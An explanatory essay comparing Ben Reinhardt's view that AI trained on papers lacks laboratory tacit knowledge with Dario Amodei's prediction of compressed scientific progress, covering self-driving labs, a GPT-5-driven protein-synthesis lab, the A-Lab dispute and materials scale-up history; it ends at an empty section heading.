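# Ben Reinhardt on what AI can and cannot do to accelerate science and technology

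## Ben Reinhardt's work and the claim that AI will compress scientific progress

Ben Reinhardt is an American engineer who founded Speculative Technologies, a nonprofit research organisation for new materials and manufacturing methods. He writes mostly about why promising technologies stall between a laboratory result and everyday use, and about the institutions that pay for research. Only a small part of his writing is about AI. In an August 2025 essay and a December 2025 interview, he argued that AI could speed up science a great deal, but that training it on scientific papers will not be enough.

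Some people in the AI industry expect a much faster and broader change. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that advanced AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. This is a specific version of the compression claim, that advanced AI will fit many decades of scientific progress into a few years.

Four terms recur below. Tacit knowledge, which people in industry often call process knowledge, is know-how that people use in their work but have not written down. A bottleneck is a step that limits the speed of a whole process, so speeding up the other steps helps little. Scale-up means turning a process that makes grams in a laboratory into one that makes tonnes in a factory at a usable price. Pre-commercial research may lead to a product but does not attract investors because it is too uncertain, it is too slow or its benefits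 are shared too widely.

### Career and Speculative Technologies

Before Reinhardt started his own organization to develop new technology, he tried most of the existing kinds. He trained as a mechanical engineer and spent his summers at NASA. For his doctorate at Cornell, he worked on an electromagnetic "tractor beam" that would let a robot crawl around the outside of a space station. He then joined Magic Leap, which makes augmented-reality headsets, and later started a company to put remotely operated robots in older people's homes. The Foresight Institute's short profile, *Ben Reinhardt*, also lists time at Entrepreneur First in Singapore, where he helped people start companies, and at the venture capital firm Susa Ventures.

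In the essay announcing Speculative Technologies, Reinhardt described this career as a search for the right institution and explained why each one fell short. In academia, novelty mattered more than working systems. NASA had to justify its spending to Congress in advance, which is hard for the most original work. Magic Leap's technology needed more research, but pressure to justify a valuation of over a billion dollars with quick results led to short-term design decisions. His own company faced the same pressure in a market where it could have captured little of the value it created. He found that venture capitalists have their own investors, who want large returns on a fixed timescale.

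He then turned to history, particularly that of DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. He gives DARPA significant credit for the internet, RNA vaccines and autonomous vehicles. He most wanted to copy its use of programme managers, who each have wide authority to coordinate several projects towards a single technical goal. He set out a plan for a private equivalent in a 278-page white paper. A launch article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted names Schmidt Futures, Patrick Collison, Protocol Labs and the Sloan Foundation as the first backers of Speculative Technologies. It opened in 2023 as a nonprofit because Reinhardt thinks such research rarely makes money for its funders. He wrote that DARPA would not have turned a profit over its lifetime even with a 1% stake in every company that depends on the internet.

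Reinhardt described how the programmes work in a December 2024 interview with OSV, a venture and media company on whose advisory council he sits. A programme leader first draws up a roadmap and looks for facts that, if true, would make the technology worthless. Quick experiments then test these. If the idea survives, the leader coordinates outside laboratories and companies, or hires a team, to build the technology, and plans from the start how it will reach users. The most advanced example at that time was "nanomodular electronics", an attempt to make transistors in a vat, as chemists make chemicals, instead of etching them into silicon, and then wire them together on demand. Early work had shown only that the idea was not impossible. Most of the other projects, he admitted, had not yet shown results. His account of what slows technology down therefore rests much more on his reading of history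 and his own career than on finished programmes.

He gave two reasons for concentrating on materials and manufacturing. One is that other technologies depend on them. The people who first made stainless steel wanted better knives and forks, and could not have imagined that drug makers would use it for vats to grow genetically modified bacteria. The other is that this work often needs too much research for a startup and too much engineering and coordination for an academic laboratory. In Speculative Technologies' *Materials and Manufacturing Underpin Civilization*, he wrote, "to be maximally provocative", that the materials and processes behind an ordinary electronic device matter more to progress than the smallpox vaccine.

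### What Reinhardt has said about AI

The longer of Reinhardt's two statements is *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works*, which the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published on 11 August 2025. In it, he pictures AI as "a legion of graduate students, technicians, and potentially senior researchers". These systems could run day and night anywhere in the world without getting bored or needing years of training. He thinks they could reverse decades of declining research productivity and speed the discovery of new materials, drugs and energy technologies.

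He thinks present systems fall short of this because so much of science is hands-on work and tacit knowledge that no dataset contains. He is impressed by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, but regards it as a specialised tool that succeeded because scientists had already assembled a clean database of protein structures. His remedy is a new kind of laboratory that would record its work and train AI on the recordings. He suggests that such laboratories could make research 10 to 100 times more productive in the fields they cover. He does not derive the figure, so it is best read as an ambition, but it shows that he is not sceptical of AI in science as such.

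Reinhardt made the second, much shorter statement on 4 December 2025 in *The economics of discovery, with Ben Reinhardt*, an episode about research funding on the writer Patrick McKenzie's podcast, Complex Systems. They were discussing how often a published result works only in the laboratory that produced it. Reinhardt said that teaching AI to do all of science by training it on papers was an idea "that I personally think is not going to happen". McKenzie replied that one still has to hope AI will accelerate science. "It certainly could," Reinhardt said. McKenzie added that physical experiments would limit the pace for a while, because nobody yet has a simulation of the world good enough to replace them. They then returned to how the United States funds science.

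Here Reinhardt doubts only that an AI trained on papers could do all of science. An AI system that learned from other kinds of data, or that took over only part of the work, would not contradict him. The exchange is only a few sentences long, which is too short to support a whole theory of AI.

Much of what people might take for Reinhardt's view of AI comes from his comments on materials. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reports in *AI has been touted as a way of speeding up materials discovery* that Reinhardt said at a conference that discovery "is not the bottleneck" in getting better materials. In *Why it's so hard to scale up new materials*, he attributes the difficulty to the long path from a test-tube sample to a commodity that factories produce by the megaton. If he is right, software that proposes thousands of new compounds speeds up a step that was not limiting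 progress. This inference from his position concerns only one use of AI and does not rule out that AI could also help with scale-up.

The December 2025 interview appears to be his latest substantial comment on the subject, so his published views predate the AI systems of 2026.

### Amodei's case for compression

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with every tool available to a person working through a computer. It can work unsupervised on tasks that last days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots remotely. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The 5 to 10 years in his prediction begin when such a system exists.

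Fifty to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years is a speed-up of about ten times, though pairing opposite ends of the two ranges gives anywhere from five to twenty. The prediction covers biology and medicine. Amodei says AI will also affect manufacturing and energy, but he makes no estimate for them in the essay's framework.

Amodei also rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds when something else is in short supply. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei wants people to ask the same about intelligence, and he lists five things that could limit how much extra intelligence helps.

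- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments have to follow one another because each depends on the last. A large project may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, and powerful AI would do only slightly better.
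- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and an AI system that respected people would have to work within them. Clinical trials are his main example.
- **Physical laws.** These are absolute.

Reinhardt could accept most of this list. The disagreement starts with Amodei's next claim, that most of these limits weaken with time. A limit that is fixed this year may give way once researchers have better methods. AI might devise a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, help build the larger particle accelerator that produces the missing data, or improve how clinical trials work. Amodei expects other shortages to severely limit what AI can do at first, and AI to find more and more ways around them.

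He supports this for biology by estimating that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools or techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, new kinds of microscope and cheap genome sequencing. They matter because they let biologists get past the obstacles on his list, especially poor data and complexity. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that they come from skill rather than luck. More skill should then produce more of them, and he thinks the rate could rise tenfold or more. Glenn Lockwood, who published notes on the essay, found the point about repeat discoverers "powerfully compelling".

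The argument is good, but the pattern has another possible explanation. Researchers who succeed repeatedly also tend to keep their equipment, colleagues and practical laboratory habits. If those contribute much of the success, adding intelligence alone would raise the rate by less than Amodei expects. The figures are also his own estimates, and he warns that everything in the essay could easily be wrong.

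A passage that Lockwood quotes shows how much weight Amodei gives to delay. He is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years happening in one year. Both imply at least 100 times the normal rate of progress, but the two views are consistent if physical delays matter most at the beginning. An eight-month experiment uses up most of the first year however intelligent its designer is, while a decade leaves time to invent a quicker experiment.

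Amodei has kept the main assumption since then, and he repeated his definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. In 2024 he thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026. In the new essay he wrote that it could be one to two years away, which means 2027 at the earliest, and that it might take considerably longer. He does not appear to have withdrawn or changed the estimate of 50 to 100 years.

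### Where the two positions differ

Reinhardt does not appear to have answered Amodei directly, so this comparison relies on what each has written separately. Both want AI to do research rather than only analyse data. The gain Reinhardt hopes for in his chosen fields is at least as large as the one Amodei predicts for biology, though research productivity and elapsed time are different measures, and a large gain in productivity need not shorten the time by as much.

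Amodei and Reinhardt give AI different roles, however. Amodei compares it to a principal investigator, the senior scientist who runs a laboratory and tells graduate students which experiments to do. Reinhardt's legion consists mainly of the graduate students and technicians. A brilliant director solves the problem if science lacks good ideas about what to try, but helps much less if it lacks people who can get the apparatus to work. Amodei also expects AI to do nearly everything biologists do, including the practical work, through robots and human assistants. Reinhardt doubts that AI can learn the practical work from what scientists have written down.

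Amodei and Reinhardt also mean different things by missing data. Amodei's example, from physics, involves measurements nobody has made, while Reinhardt's examples involve laboratory know-how that nobody has recorded. Reinhardt's kind of shortage should be easier to fix, since that requires cameras and logs rather than a new accelerator. But he thinks existing universities and companies will not do it, and the programme he proposes would run for eight years, about as long as Amodei expects AI to take to achieve a century of progress in biology.

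In the economic model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining bottlenecks limit progress. Amodei and Reinhardt could agree completely about how productive AI is at the tasks it can do, but they would still disagree about how soon it will take over the practical tasks and whether intelligence can loosen the remaining bottlenecks without new institutions. The answers may also differ between Amodei's field and Reinhardt's, because a new material has to be manufactured before it is of much use.

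## Experiments and the knowledge that papers leave out

Scientists usually write papers to report what worked, and they leave out most of the failed attempts, equipment adjustments and small precautions behind the result. Often nobody records these anywhere else. Reinhardt's case against training AI only on papers begins with this omission. A model that has read every paper on a technique may still lack the knowledge a technician needs when the experiment goes wrong. Reinhardt compares training on papers alone to learning surgery from textbooks without watching an operation or handling the instruments.

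### The carbon nanotube example

His main example is the manufacture of carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that may be useful in electronics. In the usual method, a gas containing carbon flows over hot particles of a metal catalyst, and the tubes grow on the particles. A published recipe might amount to little more than heating the carbon source to 800°C in a reactor with a nickel catalyst.

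Someone could follow that recipe exactly and still fail. Reinhardt points out that the reactor needs three hours to reach an even temperature and that contamination from the previous run affects the yield. "Nickel catalyst" means particles of a specific size, prepared in a specific way. The carbon source also varies between supplier batches.

When a run fails, which he says happens constantly, the researcher has to find out why. The temperature may have been uneven, the gas flow may have been turbulent, something may have contaminated the catalyst, or the surface the tubes grow on may have been badly prepared. The researcher adjusts dozens of settings, guided by how things look, how the equipment sounds, what measurements along the way show and what a normal run is like. To learn this from data, a model would need records of many failed runs matched to their causes, and researchers rarely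 publish those.

He finds the same pattern in other fields. Cells grow at different rates in different parts of an incubator because the temperature varies inside it. Building vibrations push lasers out of alignment during the day. Even computer simulations of molecules depend on numbers that somebody first had to measure.

Some of these gaps are easier to fill than others. The three-hour wait fits in one sentence, so a longer methods section would capture it, as would an AI system that questioned the technicians. The sound of a healthy reactor is much harder to put into words. Reinhardt stressed this harder problem on Complex Systems, saying that often only the laboratory that wrote a paper can do what the paper reports. Its members may try to explain the method, but it depends on fiddling with the apparatus in just the right way.

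He did not say how often this happens. Results also commonly fail to reproduce because they were wrong, and only failures caused by missing know-how support his argument.

Reinhardt held a similar view about how people learn. He once posted a drawing that showed talking to people as the right way to learn a field and reading the key papers as a misconception. Nintil's *Scaling tacit knowledge*, a reply by someone who had learned mainly by reading, distinguishes learning a field's existing knowledge from learning to do research in it. A model trained on papers could plausibly learn that knowledge without learning to do research.

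### Why AlphaFold worked

AlphaFold depended on a database that scientists had already built, even though it did no laboratory work itself. Reinhardt thinks most AI for science follows the same pattern. Researchers assemble a clean dataset, by hand or with robots, and train a specialised model on it. This approach works when a dataset can hold the relevant knowledge, but fails when success depends on combining many kinds of information and expertise.

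Materials fit the AlphaFold pattern less well than proteins do. Latent Space's *The Self-Driving Lab*, a podcast episode with Joseph Krause of the materials company Radical AI, explains why. An amino acid sequence identifies a protein, but a material with a given chemical composition can have dozens of different internal structures, depending on how it is made. A database of compositions would therefore leave out much of what determines whether a material is any good.

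Reinhardt likens today's scientific AI to language AI before large language models. Those older systems were also impressive but narrow, and they learned from curated sets of text or images. The breakthrough came from training on the whole internet, which he describes as a compilation of what people do digitally. No such compilation exists for laboratory work, because most of it leaves no digital trace. His proposed laboratories would try to create one. Shirley Ho (2026) agrees about the present state of the field, writing that a truly general scientific model "remains unfulfilled".

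Machines can also learn by practising, which the comparison leaves out. In his notes to the interview, Patrick McKenzie mentions self-play, in which a program improves at chess or Go by playing against itself instead of studying human games. Self-play works because a computer can simulate the board perfectly. Nobody can simulate a nanotube reactor that well, but an AI system with access to a real one could practise on it.

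### What AI has achieved inside computers

Reinhardt wrote in August 2025 that AI had become extremely good at things that happen entirely in computers, such as writing, coding and video. Mathematics research now belongs on that list too. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts at once, covering 17 fields from number theory to mathematical physics. Some came with formal proofs that a computer can check. The figures come from 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese news report whose headline translates in part as "after mathematics, AI should go into the laboratory".

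This fits Reinhardt's distinction, but there is another explanation for AI's lead in mathematics. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that a computer can often check a mathematical answer immediately and at negligible cost, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the good ones. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and answers only part of the question. If the cost of checking is the main obstacle, cheaper experiments would help AI even if nobody recorded any more know-how.

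*Material Discovery Bench*, a test by the start-up Discovered Materials, measures whether AI models can find new heat-conducting insulators for computer chips. All seven models found candidates that looked good in calculations, averaging between 1.3 and 4.0 per run, but only one candidate had a plausible synthesis route. This only partly supports Reinhardt, because some of the compounds may be impossible for anyone to make.

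*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a more direct test, a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* that evaluated AI systems on designing, running and analysing experiments. Models that could answer questions about the subject were not reliably competent in the laboratory, as Reinhardt would expect.

Reinhardt also wrote that AI's digital skills "haven't translated to broadly useful AI for science". That is now too sweeping, since it doesn't hold for mathematics and theoretical computer science, but it still fairly describes much laboratory research.

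### The objection that AI can learn by doing

The strongest objection to Reinhardt's argument is that AI could gain know-how the way human technicians did, by running experiments rather than reading papers. Recordings of human work would then be unnecessary.

The obvious place to try is a self-driving lab, a robotic laboratory where software chooses, runs and analyses experiments in a loop. Reinhardt's essay mentions such labs only as a source of curated datasets. Another essay in the same collection, IFP's *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025), is much more hopeful about them. It predicts that real-world testing will become the key bottleneck as AI proposes more materials, and that labs running hundreds of experiments a day could do years of research in weeks or months.

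#### The A-Lab dispute

An early and famous attempt went partly wrong. In November 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its A-Lab, working independently for 17 days, had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton then examined the results with colleagues. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al.), they concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably already known compounds. The A-Lab's predictions assumed that each kind of atom had its own fixed place in the crystal, but in the known versions different atoms share the same places at random. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the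 software's X-ray analysis was at "completely novice human level". Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied that a human could do the analysis better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later corrected their paper. In *Author Correction*, they wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the X-ray data by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive.

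This case doesn't fully support either side. The robots did the physical work well enough to make most of the target compounds, and the worst mistakes came in interpreting the results. Chemists had already published the disordered versions of many of these compounds, so not all the missing knowledge was tacit, but it took experienced chemists to see that something was wrong.

#### GPT-5 and cheaper protein production

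A more recent experiment has better evidence of success. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. All the researchers were current or former employees of OpenAI or Ginkgo. They asked GPT-5 to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. Their test protein glows green, so the robots could use a mixture's brightness to measure how much protein it had produced.

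GPT-5 designed the experiments for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held four copies each of 78 mixtures, plus controls. A program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots dispensed the liquids, kept the plates warm (usually for 20 hours) and measured the glow. GPT-5 analysed the results and planned the next round.

Over six rounds in six months, this loop tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The whole project covered about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous best of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design errors.

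GPT-5's reading proved useful. It designed the first round without any results from the laboratory, and it suggested several ingredients critical to the previous record before the team showed it the paper behind that record.

GPT-5 accounted for only part of the saving. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier mixture. The new project's standard protocol used less of both, with 25% extract instead of 30% and a little over half as much DNA. Between the third and fourth rounds, Ginkgo's staff also improved the extract and changed the DNA. GPT-5's main contribution was finding chemical mixtures that produced more protein from these expensive ingredients.

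One episode closely resembles Reinhardt's account of a failed nanotube run. In the first round, results from supposedly identical wells varied by more than 40%. GPT-5 detected this symptom from the numbers, and the staff changed the ingredients to fix the problem. They diluted some liquids so that the machine could dispense them accurately. To make solid particles less likely to form, they used a different version of one sugar-based ingredient and made another solution more alkaline. They tested the liquids by hand. Afterwards, the typical variation on a plate fell to 17%.

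From the fourth round, the researchers gave GPT-5 much more information about the laboratory work, including reagent batch numbers, dispensing errors and how long each plate had actually spent in the incubator. The nanotube recipe lacked this sort of detail. Results improved sharply, but GPT-5 also gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the record-holding paper in the same round, just after the improvements to the extract and DNA, so nobody can tell how much the extra details helped.

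People also wrote the robots' protocols, bought the new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, prepared the liquids and loaded the machines. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that laboratory work "still involves practical details that need experienced operators". The optimisation also covered only one protein. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on 12 others, it detected nine, and only six were abundant enough to see with a standard laboratory test.

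### What these results change

The protein experiment weakens Reinhardt's argument. Training on papers was not enough for GPT-5 to beat the published record, but the model succeeded by also using the results of its own experiments, without years of lab video and equipment logs. Reinhardt seems to overstate the need for such recordings when robots can already do the work and a machine can score the result quickly.

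Nanotubes may be one of those problems, at least in part. Smith and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Chang and others on using software to maximise the growth rate of carbon nanotubes in a closed loop. Researchers had therefore automated some of the tuning five years before Reinhardt's essay, though their goal was narrower than the large-scale production he had in mind.

Slow experiments are a greater difficulty. If every run needed a fresh three-hour warm-up, warming up a single reactor for 36,000 runs would take more than 12 years. A hundred reactors would cut that to about six weeks, but they might not all behave the same way. Choosing experiments better would also help. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a language model matched the colour of target dye mixtures in fewer attempts than a standard optimisation method, in campaigns of only 48 experiments. Mixing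 dyes is a very simple task, though, and it is unclear how far the advantage extends to harder ones.

Most self-driving labs also work within limits that people set in advance. They typically search a defined range of recipes or conditions for the best one, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains. Some now do more, such as a robot called Eve at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Researchers there gave Eve language models and automated reasoning, and it can propose questions about yeast, recommend experiments to answer them and revise its ideas afterwards. Eve's developers still expect people to set the priorities and interpret the wider significance of the results, according to *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026).

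Reinhardt's point about troubleshooting holds up best. AI is getting better at noticing that an experiment has failed, but a person often still has to fix the cause. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues built an agent for a chemistry laboratory that could interpret measurements and flag failed experiments, within limits that people had set (*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, 2026). Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but its robots cannot always recover when a rack jams or a sample spills at night. A graduate student then gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely.

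Better robots could take over some of these repairs. Until then, automation moves part of the tacit knowledge from the people who run experiments to the people who keep the robots working. Early on, Ceder's team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. A model trained on the A-Lab's scientific results would probably not learn that trick. Smith and colleagues did describe their changes to the liquids in a supplement to their paper, which is available to later models.

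## Getting a material from the laboratory to the factory

At a conference about getting new materials out of the laboratory, Reinhardt said that discovery "is not the bottleneck." Science|Business reported a complaint at the conference that scientists can make tiny amounts of promising materials but have no route to larger production and no guarantee that a material will work well in the real world. Builders still rely largely on steel, glass and concrete, which date back centuries or even millennia.

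Reinhardt made the fuller case in *Getting materials out of the lab* (2024), an essay for the magazine Works in Progress. He follows a material from the test tube to the factory and looks for where it gets stuck. The essay does not discuss AI, but if Reinhardt is right, one can infer that AI will have to shorten the stages after discovery too.

### From a gram to a tonne

A laboratory typically makes less than a gram of a new material a day, while a factory has to make more than a tonne, over a million times as much. Reinhardt compares laboratory samples to goods handcrafted by people with advanced degrees. Making more of the material by adding more of these people and more test tubes would cost billions of dollars per kilogram, so engineers have to find another way to make it.

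Reinhardt thinks the word "scaling" hides several different problems. One is consistency. A researcher can declare success when a small fraction of a sample has the desired property, but a factory that had to throw the rest away would waste too much money. Another is standardisation, or making the material with equipment manufacturers already use. A third is streamlining the process by replacing separate batches with a continuous flow, much as Henry Ford moved cars past his workers instead of moving workers between cars.

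Large equipment also behaves differently from small equipment. A tank ten times as wide as a flask of the same shape holds 1,000 times as much, but has only 100 times as much wall to lose heat through, so a reaction that stayed cool in the flask may overheat in the tank. Other problems are present in the laboratory but too small to notice. Reinhardt's example is battery materials that produce toxic by-products in the parts-per-million range. At one part per million, a gram of material comes with a millionth of a gram of by-product, which a laboratory would not detect. A factory making a tonne of material a day would produce a gram of by-product a day.

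Some failures begin with what researchers choose to measure. They often test a new battery anode, the electrode that stores lithium when the battery charges, in a cell with a practically unlimited supply of lithium. The same anode may be useless in a real battery, where lithium is limited, because it wears the battery out too fast. Carbon nanotubes are extremely strong for their weight, but they are hard to grow beyond a few centimetres, and a cable maker needs that strength over a much greater length.

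AI could help most here by changing which materials researchers pursue. In *Born-Qualified*, Spurgeon, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) propose that automated research should consider cost, durability and ease of manufacture from the start. They use lithium-sulphur batteries to show what happens otherwise. In theory, the material could store 5 to 10 times as much charge per gram as lithium-ion materials. Researchers focused on that figure and tested small cells over 50 to 200 charging cycles, although the loss of capacity accelerates after 100. Once they added the other parts a working battery needs, the expected tenfold improvement shrank to about twofold.

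The proposal grew out of a May 2025 workshop at a US national laboratory. According to *AI Could Help Bridge Valley of Death for New Materials* (Dreves, 2025), more than 50 specialists in AI, robotics, chemistry and materials named the gap between laboratory discoveries and viable products as a chief challenge. This supports Reinhardt's view well, because many of these specialists build the systems that speed up discovery. But their remedy is still a plan, and the paper's detailed example is hypothetical.

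*AI model predicts how certain solid materials form in minutes* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a narrower tool that already exists. The software, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, predicts which compounds, including unwanted impurities, will appear as certain solids are heated. A researcher could use it to reject a bad recipe before trying it. It is unclear whether such a model could predict a toxic trace impurity, which is harder than predicting the main ones.

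### Pilot plants and certification

Engineers next build a pilot plant, a small version of the factory that might make 100 kilograms per batch. Ideally, they can then use bigger tanks or faster conveyor belts without changing the material's properties, but Reinhardt says that often doesn't happen.

AI could reduce the number of trials at this stage. *Artificial Intelligence in Scalable Materials Synthesis and Manufacturing* (2025), a review, describes several methods. Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one and can map the range of conditions in which a process works. Other software learns to control the process while it runs, or estimates whether the product could be cheap enough to sell.

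These methods need data from the right scale. Spurgeon and colleagues warn that machine-learning models struggle in conditions unlike those they learned from, and conditions in a factory tank may be very different from those in a laboratory flask. They want models that represent physical causes, such as how heat moves, as well as patterns in past results. They also want public collections of failed scale-up attempts. Reinhardt similarly complains that papers leave out failures, but the lack of industrial records may be harder to fix because companies treat much of this information as a trade secret. He notes that large manufacturers won't tell start-ups everything they require of a new material, and an AI system can't design for requirements it hasn't been given.

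The pilot plant also supplies material for certification, the tests that customers demand before they will use something new. Engineers measure how the material responds to heat, pressure, stretching and fire, and look for ways it can fail. A material for a military aircraft needs far more testing than one for a fence post. The most profitable uses tend to require the most testing, and Reinhardt says start-ups often run out of money while pursuing them. Contributors to the UK government's *Advanced Materials* consultation said that missing standards confuse customers and could also delay large-scale adoption.

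Some of these tests are slow because they measure how a material ages. Spurgeon and colleagues suggest using a battery's first charging cycles to predict its long-term performance. If the predictions proved reliable, developers could abandon poor candidates early. Somebody would still have to run the long tests to check the predictions, and buyers of safety-critical parts would probably keep asking for physical evidence.

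### Factories and buyers

Even a certified material from a pilot plant is usually too expensive or scarce to sell. Lowering the price requires a full-sized factory, which often needs custom machinery, high-voltage power lines and a series of permits. A typical carbon fibre plant makes 1,500 tonnes a year. To illustrate the possible cost of a factory, Reinhardt cites rumours that Tesla's battery Gigafactory cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

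AI might help engineers design such a plant, but choosing a material that existing factories can make would save much more. Spurgeon and colleagues compared solar cells, batteries and power electronics, and found that technologies tend to sell better when the commercial product performs nearly as well as the laboratory version. Cadmium telluride solar cells are far from their theoretical limit even in the laboratory, but commercial panels perform about as well as the laboratory cells and have won customers despite strong competition from silicon. Sales could also drive performance, since a product that sells well attracts the investment needed to improve it.

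To raise the money for a factory, a company has to say who will buy the material, and often nobody knows. Engineers won't find good uses for a material until it is cheap enough to experiment with, and it won't become cheap until somebody builds the factory. Aerogels, for example, are very light solids that insulate so well that a flame on one side barely warms the other. They remain little used because any prototype containing them costs too much.

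AI may help find uses for materials. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Materials Science* (2026) predicts that it will identify new applications for known materials as well as new materials. A convincing list of applications might persuade an investor to pay for a pilot plant sooner, but it wouldn't reduce the cost of producing the first tonne.

### The history of carbon fibre

Reinhardt's longest example is carbon fibre, which Roger Bacon discovered in 1958. It is about as strong as steel under tension and much less dense, but manufacturers first sold it as cheap home insulation. They also tried it in turbine blades and as a replacement for fibreglass, and both products failed. Its first famous success was in the shaft of a golf club that Gay Brewer used to win a tournament in Japan.

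The best-known failure was at Rolls-Royce, which tried carbon fibre fan blades to keep its RB211 jet engine light. The engine's fan was seven feet across. Reinhardt mistakenly writes that the parts were aeroplane propellers; Time's *Rolls-Royce*, a report from the period, says they were fan blades.

On 11 May 1970, according to Hansard (1970), the record of the British Parliament, an MP asked the government to ground any aircraft of the state airline BOAC whose fans contained experimental materials. A minister refused, saying that blades made of Hyfil, Rolls-Royce's carbon fibre material, had satisfactorily completed more than 17,000 hours of operation. According to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, the RB211's new Hyfil fan had passed every other test but shattered that same month when engineers fired a chicken into it at high speed.

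Rolls-Royce had been developing titanium blades as a precaution, which meant paying for two programmes at once. The titanium blades were heavier and had their own manufacturing problems. By September 1970, the engine's development costs had reached £170.3 million, nearly double the original estimate, and each engine would cost more to build than its agreed price. The company went into receivership on 4 February 1971. Carbon fibre was only one cause. Time reported that Rolls-Royce had also promised to deliver all the engines by November 1971 or pay penalties, which people believed could reach $300 million.

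Reinhardt was wrong about the part, but the correct account illustrates his argument better. Thousands of hours of normal running had not revealed how the blades would respond to a bird strike, so software trained on those records would have had no such failure to learn from. A good simulation of the impact might have exposed the weakness earlier and more cheaply, but somebody would have had to think of running it and know how the new material broke. Times Higher Education blames the company for pushing the technology "too far, too quickly", which is a reason to be cautious about shortening this part of development.

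The first aeroplane made mostly of carbon fibre, the Boeing 787, flew in 2009, about 50 years after Bacon's discovery. Reinhardt sees a similar interval for lithium-ion batteries, from a NASA battery of 1965 to widespread use in the mid-2000s. He infers from these cases that a laboratory material takes 40 to 50 years to become useful beyond its first niches. Researchers isolated the properties of pure carbon nanotubes in 1991, so at that pace a nanotube space elevator would not be overdue until about 2040.

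This sample contains only two completed cases and a forecast, and both completed cases are successes. Gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that beats silicon in some respects, has never found widespread use, so it has no interval to count. The intervals also depend on which dates are chosen, since golfers were using carbon fibre decades before airlines bought the 787. Broader evidence supports a long delay, though not a specific number of years. UC Santa Barbara (2022) summarised a paper by three of its materials chemists, who found that the major use of a new material often arrives decades after somebody first makes it.

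The delay may be shorter when a company already has a use for the material. *Charting the Path from Atom to Scale*, a statement by Atomscale, which sells AI for scale-up, says that Intel spent more than a decade working out how to manufacture transistors with a hafnium-based insulator. Intel had to change other materials in the transistor at the same time. But it knew exactly what it needed the insulator for and would be its own customer, while the makers of carbon fibre spent years looking for a use. If the search for a use accounts for much of the 40 to 50 years, better laboratory work and process control will remove only part of the delay.

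### Whether discovery is really solved

Some people who work on discovery disagree that the main problem lies elsewhere. Krause (2026) argues in *New materials can cost 10 years and up to $100 million* that discovery alone can take that long and cost that much. He heads Radical AI, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, as Atomscale does in its claim that the important materials are already known and only need scaling up.

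More useful evidence comes from the test by Discovered Materials, in which only one of the AI models' candidates had a plausible synthesis route. AI has made discoveries abundant if the word means formulas that look good in a computer, but materials that somebody can make and that do what the calculation predicted are still scarce.

Reinhardt's own essay gives another reason to doubt that discovery is easy. A century of systematic work has made existing materials so good that a new one has to be exceptional to replace them. He also says that scaling problems begin in the laboratory, because researchers choose materials without considering how to manufacture them. So his claim is more convincing about the number of discoveries than about their quality. Ten times as many candidates of the present kind would mostly wait for a pilot plant, but a few that were cheap and easy to make could get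 through that stage quickly. Spurgeon and colleagues largely agree. They say that researchers can now discover energy materials 10 to 100 times faster than before, that the time from laboratory to market has not fallen in proportion, and that the remaining problem includes "discovering the right things".

### How much time AI could save

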